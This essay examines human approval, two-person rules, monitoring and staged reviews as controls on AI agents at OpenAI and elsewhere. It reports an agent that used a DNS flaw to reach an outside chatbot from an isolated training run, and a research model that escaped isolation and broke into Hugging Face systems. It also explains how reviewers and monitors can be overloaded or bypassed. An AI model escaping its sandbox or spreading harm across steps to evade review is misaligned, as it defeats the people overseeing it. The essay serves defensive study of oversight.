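A short list of actions that need approval can include only those that somebody recognized as dangerous when writing it. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to have no internet access during training sent questions to an outside chatbot. It used a flaw in the settings of DNS, the system that looks up website addresses, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. Few people would have thought to put an address lookup on such a list.

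Harm may also be spread over many steps. If an agent copies one page of a confidential file into each of 300 emails, no single email looks serious. A reviewer who sees the emails one at a time, mixed with hundreds of others, has little chance of noticing the pattern. Software that adds up what has left the city's systems would be more likely to detect the leak.

One response is to let software choose what the person sees. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI generally requires staff who use Codex, its coding agent, to turn on Auto-Review, which flags operations that look risky and refers them to the user. This can catch things that a fixed list would miss. But the person checks only what the software refers, so most of the checking has moved to the software. If the software fails to recognize the same dangers as the agent, the person never sees those actions.

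Checking takes far more human time when agents work in large groups. OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. If each agent took one action an hour that needed three minutes of human attention, a person would need 500 hours to review one hour of the group's work. OpenAI cites the volume of actions that nobody examines individually as one reason for strict controls during research.

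Adding reviewers doesn't help if none of them can judge the work. The Air Force requires each member of a two-person team to be able to detect an incorrect act, but approval software usually requires only a login. A reviewer can check a payment without understanding how the agent chose the supplier, because a delivery note shows whether the salt arrived. A change to the code that trains an AI model may come with no similar record. Before reviewers approve an action, the city or an AI company could at least ask them to write down what it will change and how to undo it, so that those who can't answer know they aren't really checking.

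### Where AI companies require several people

A two-person rule is easiest to justify when the act is rare and the possible damage is large. Copying a model's weights is a good example. Whoever has a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer can't get the copy back.

In 2024, RAND researchers proposed tighter control over access to model weights, including multi-party authorization. Anthropic said in May 2025 that its new security measures included two-party authorization for such access. By then, weight security was a standard part of company policies, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted 11 that addressed it. A policy can address weight security without requiring two people to authorize access, so the count doesn't show how many companies have a two-person rule.

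A two-person rule can't cover every use of a model's weights, because a company's servers load them all the time to answer users' questions and nobody could approve each load by hand. People can approve unusual requests, such as copying the weights to a new location. The protection then depends on the software that distinguishes unusual requests from ordinary ones. If AI agents write changes to that software and colleagues approve them without comment, as they often did at the company He et al. studied, an agent could weaken the two-person rule without asking for the weights.

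OpenAI also holds reviews as a model moves toward release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026). Before a model enters a new stage, both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review.

| Stage | Who uses the model, and where | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train and test it in isolation, without internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
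| Staff use | Employees use it for real work, with access to the internet, internal messages and source code | The model's own behavior, automated filters and monitoring |
| Release | The public and other organizations | The model's own behavior, automated filters and later investigation |

These reviews avoid the problem of volume because a company makes only a few such decisions a year and can spend weeks on each. Reviewers also see the model as a whole instead of one action at a time. But they depend on test results and summaries that the developers prepare, so priming is a risk here too.

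It is also unclear whether the reviews amount to a second key. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. The advisers can therefore object to a release but cannot stop it, whereas either officer in a missile launch center can refuse to turn a key. The November document keeps the group and the committee, and the group checks some of the decisions at each stage.

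Reviews between stages also don't prevent harm within a stage. In July 2026, a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release got past its isolation during a cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face. The model had not reached the review for staff use. OpenAI has since moved toward checks during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models.

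The DNS incident shows how long a human decision can take even when the monitoring works. OpenAI's monitoring system detected the agent's behavior within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated.

OpenAI has since built a central system that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This shortens the delay after someone decides to stop a model, but most of the delay in September seems to have come before that decision. The company no longer waits for a person in the clearest cases. If monitoring detects that a model in research has reached the internet, the system automatically stops the job and alerts the security staff.

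A deadline can deal with less clear cases. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would halt a flagged process if staff could not clear the alert within 30 minutes. Under such a rule, if a reviewer is slow or overloaded, the company loses computing time, but the flagged process does not keep running. (The September job ran well past 30 minutes, so either the rule did not cover it or something went wrong.) The reviewer can still defeat the rule by clearing alerts without reading them, and a deadline makes that more tempting.

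### Changing the load and the evidence

An experiment could test whether reviewers miss bad actions because they lack time or because they lack ability. A company would have trained reviewers approve an agent's actions in a copy of its systems for a month, because boredom takes time to set in. Some would get 50 actions a day, some 200 and some 1,000. Half of each group would see the source documents first, and the other half would see the agent's explanation first. The company would plant only two bad actions per reviewer, since frequent ones would keep people unrealistically alert. With 100 reviewers, each group would still have 200 chances to catch a bad action.

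If reviewers with 50 actions a day caught nearly all the planted actions and those with 1,000 caught few, companies could fix the check by hiring more reviewers or sending them fewer actions, which would support the structural case. If reviewers missed most of the planted actions even with 50 a day and the source documents, the critics would be right that the reviewer had stopped being a real second party.

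The company that He and colleagues studied could use its own records to learn more quickly whether silent approvals help. It could pay experienced engineers to spend an hour on each of 500 changes that somebody approved without comment and 500 similar ones that no person reviewed. If the two groups contained about the same number of serious faults, the silent approvals had added little. The engineers would also miss some well-hidden faults, so the company should plant a few to see how many they miss.
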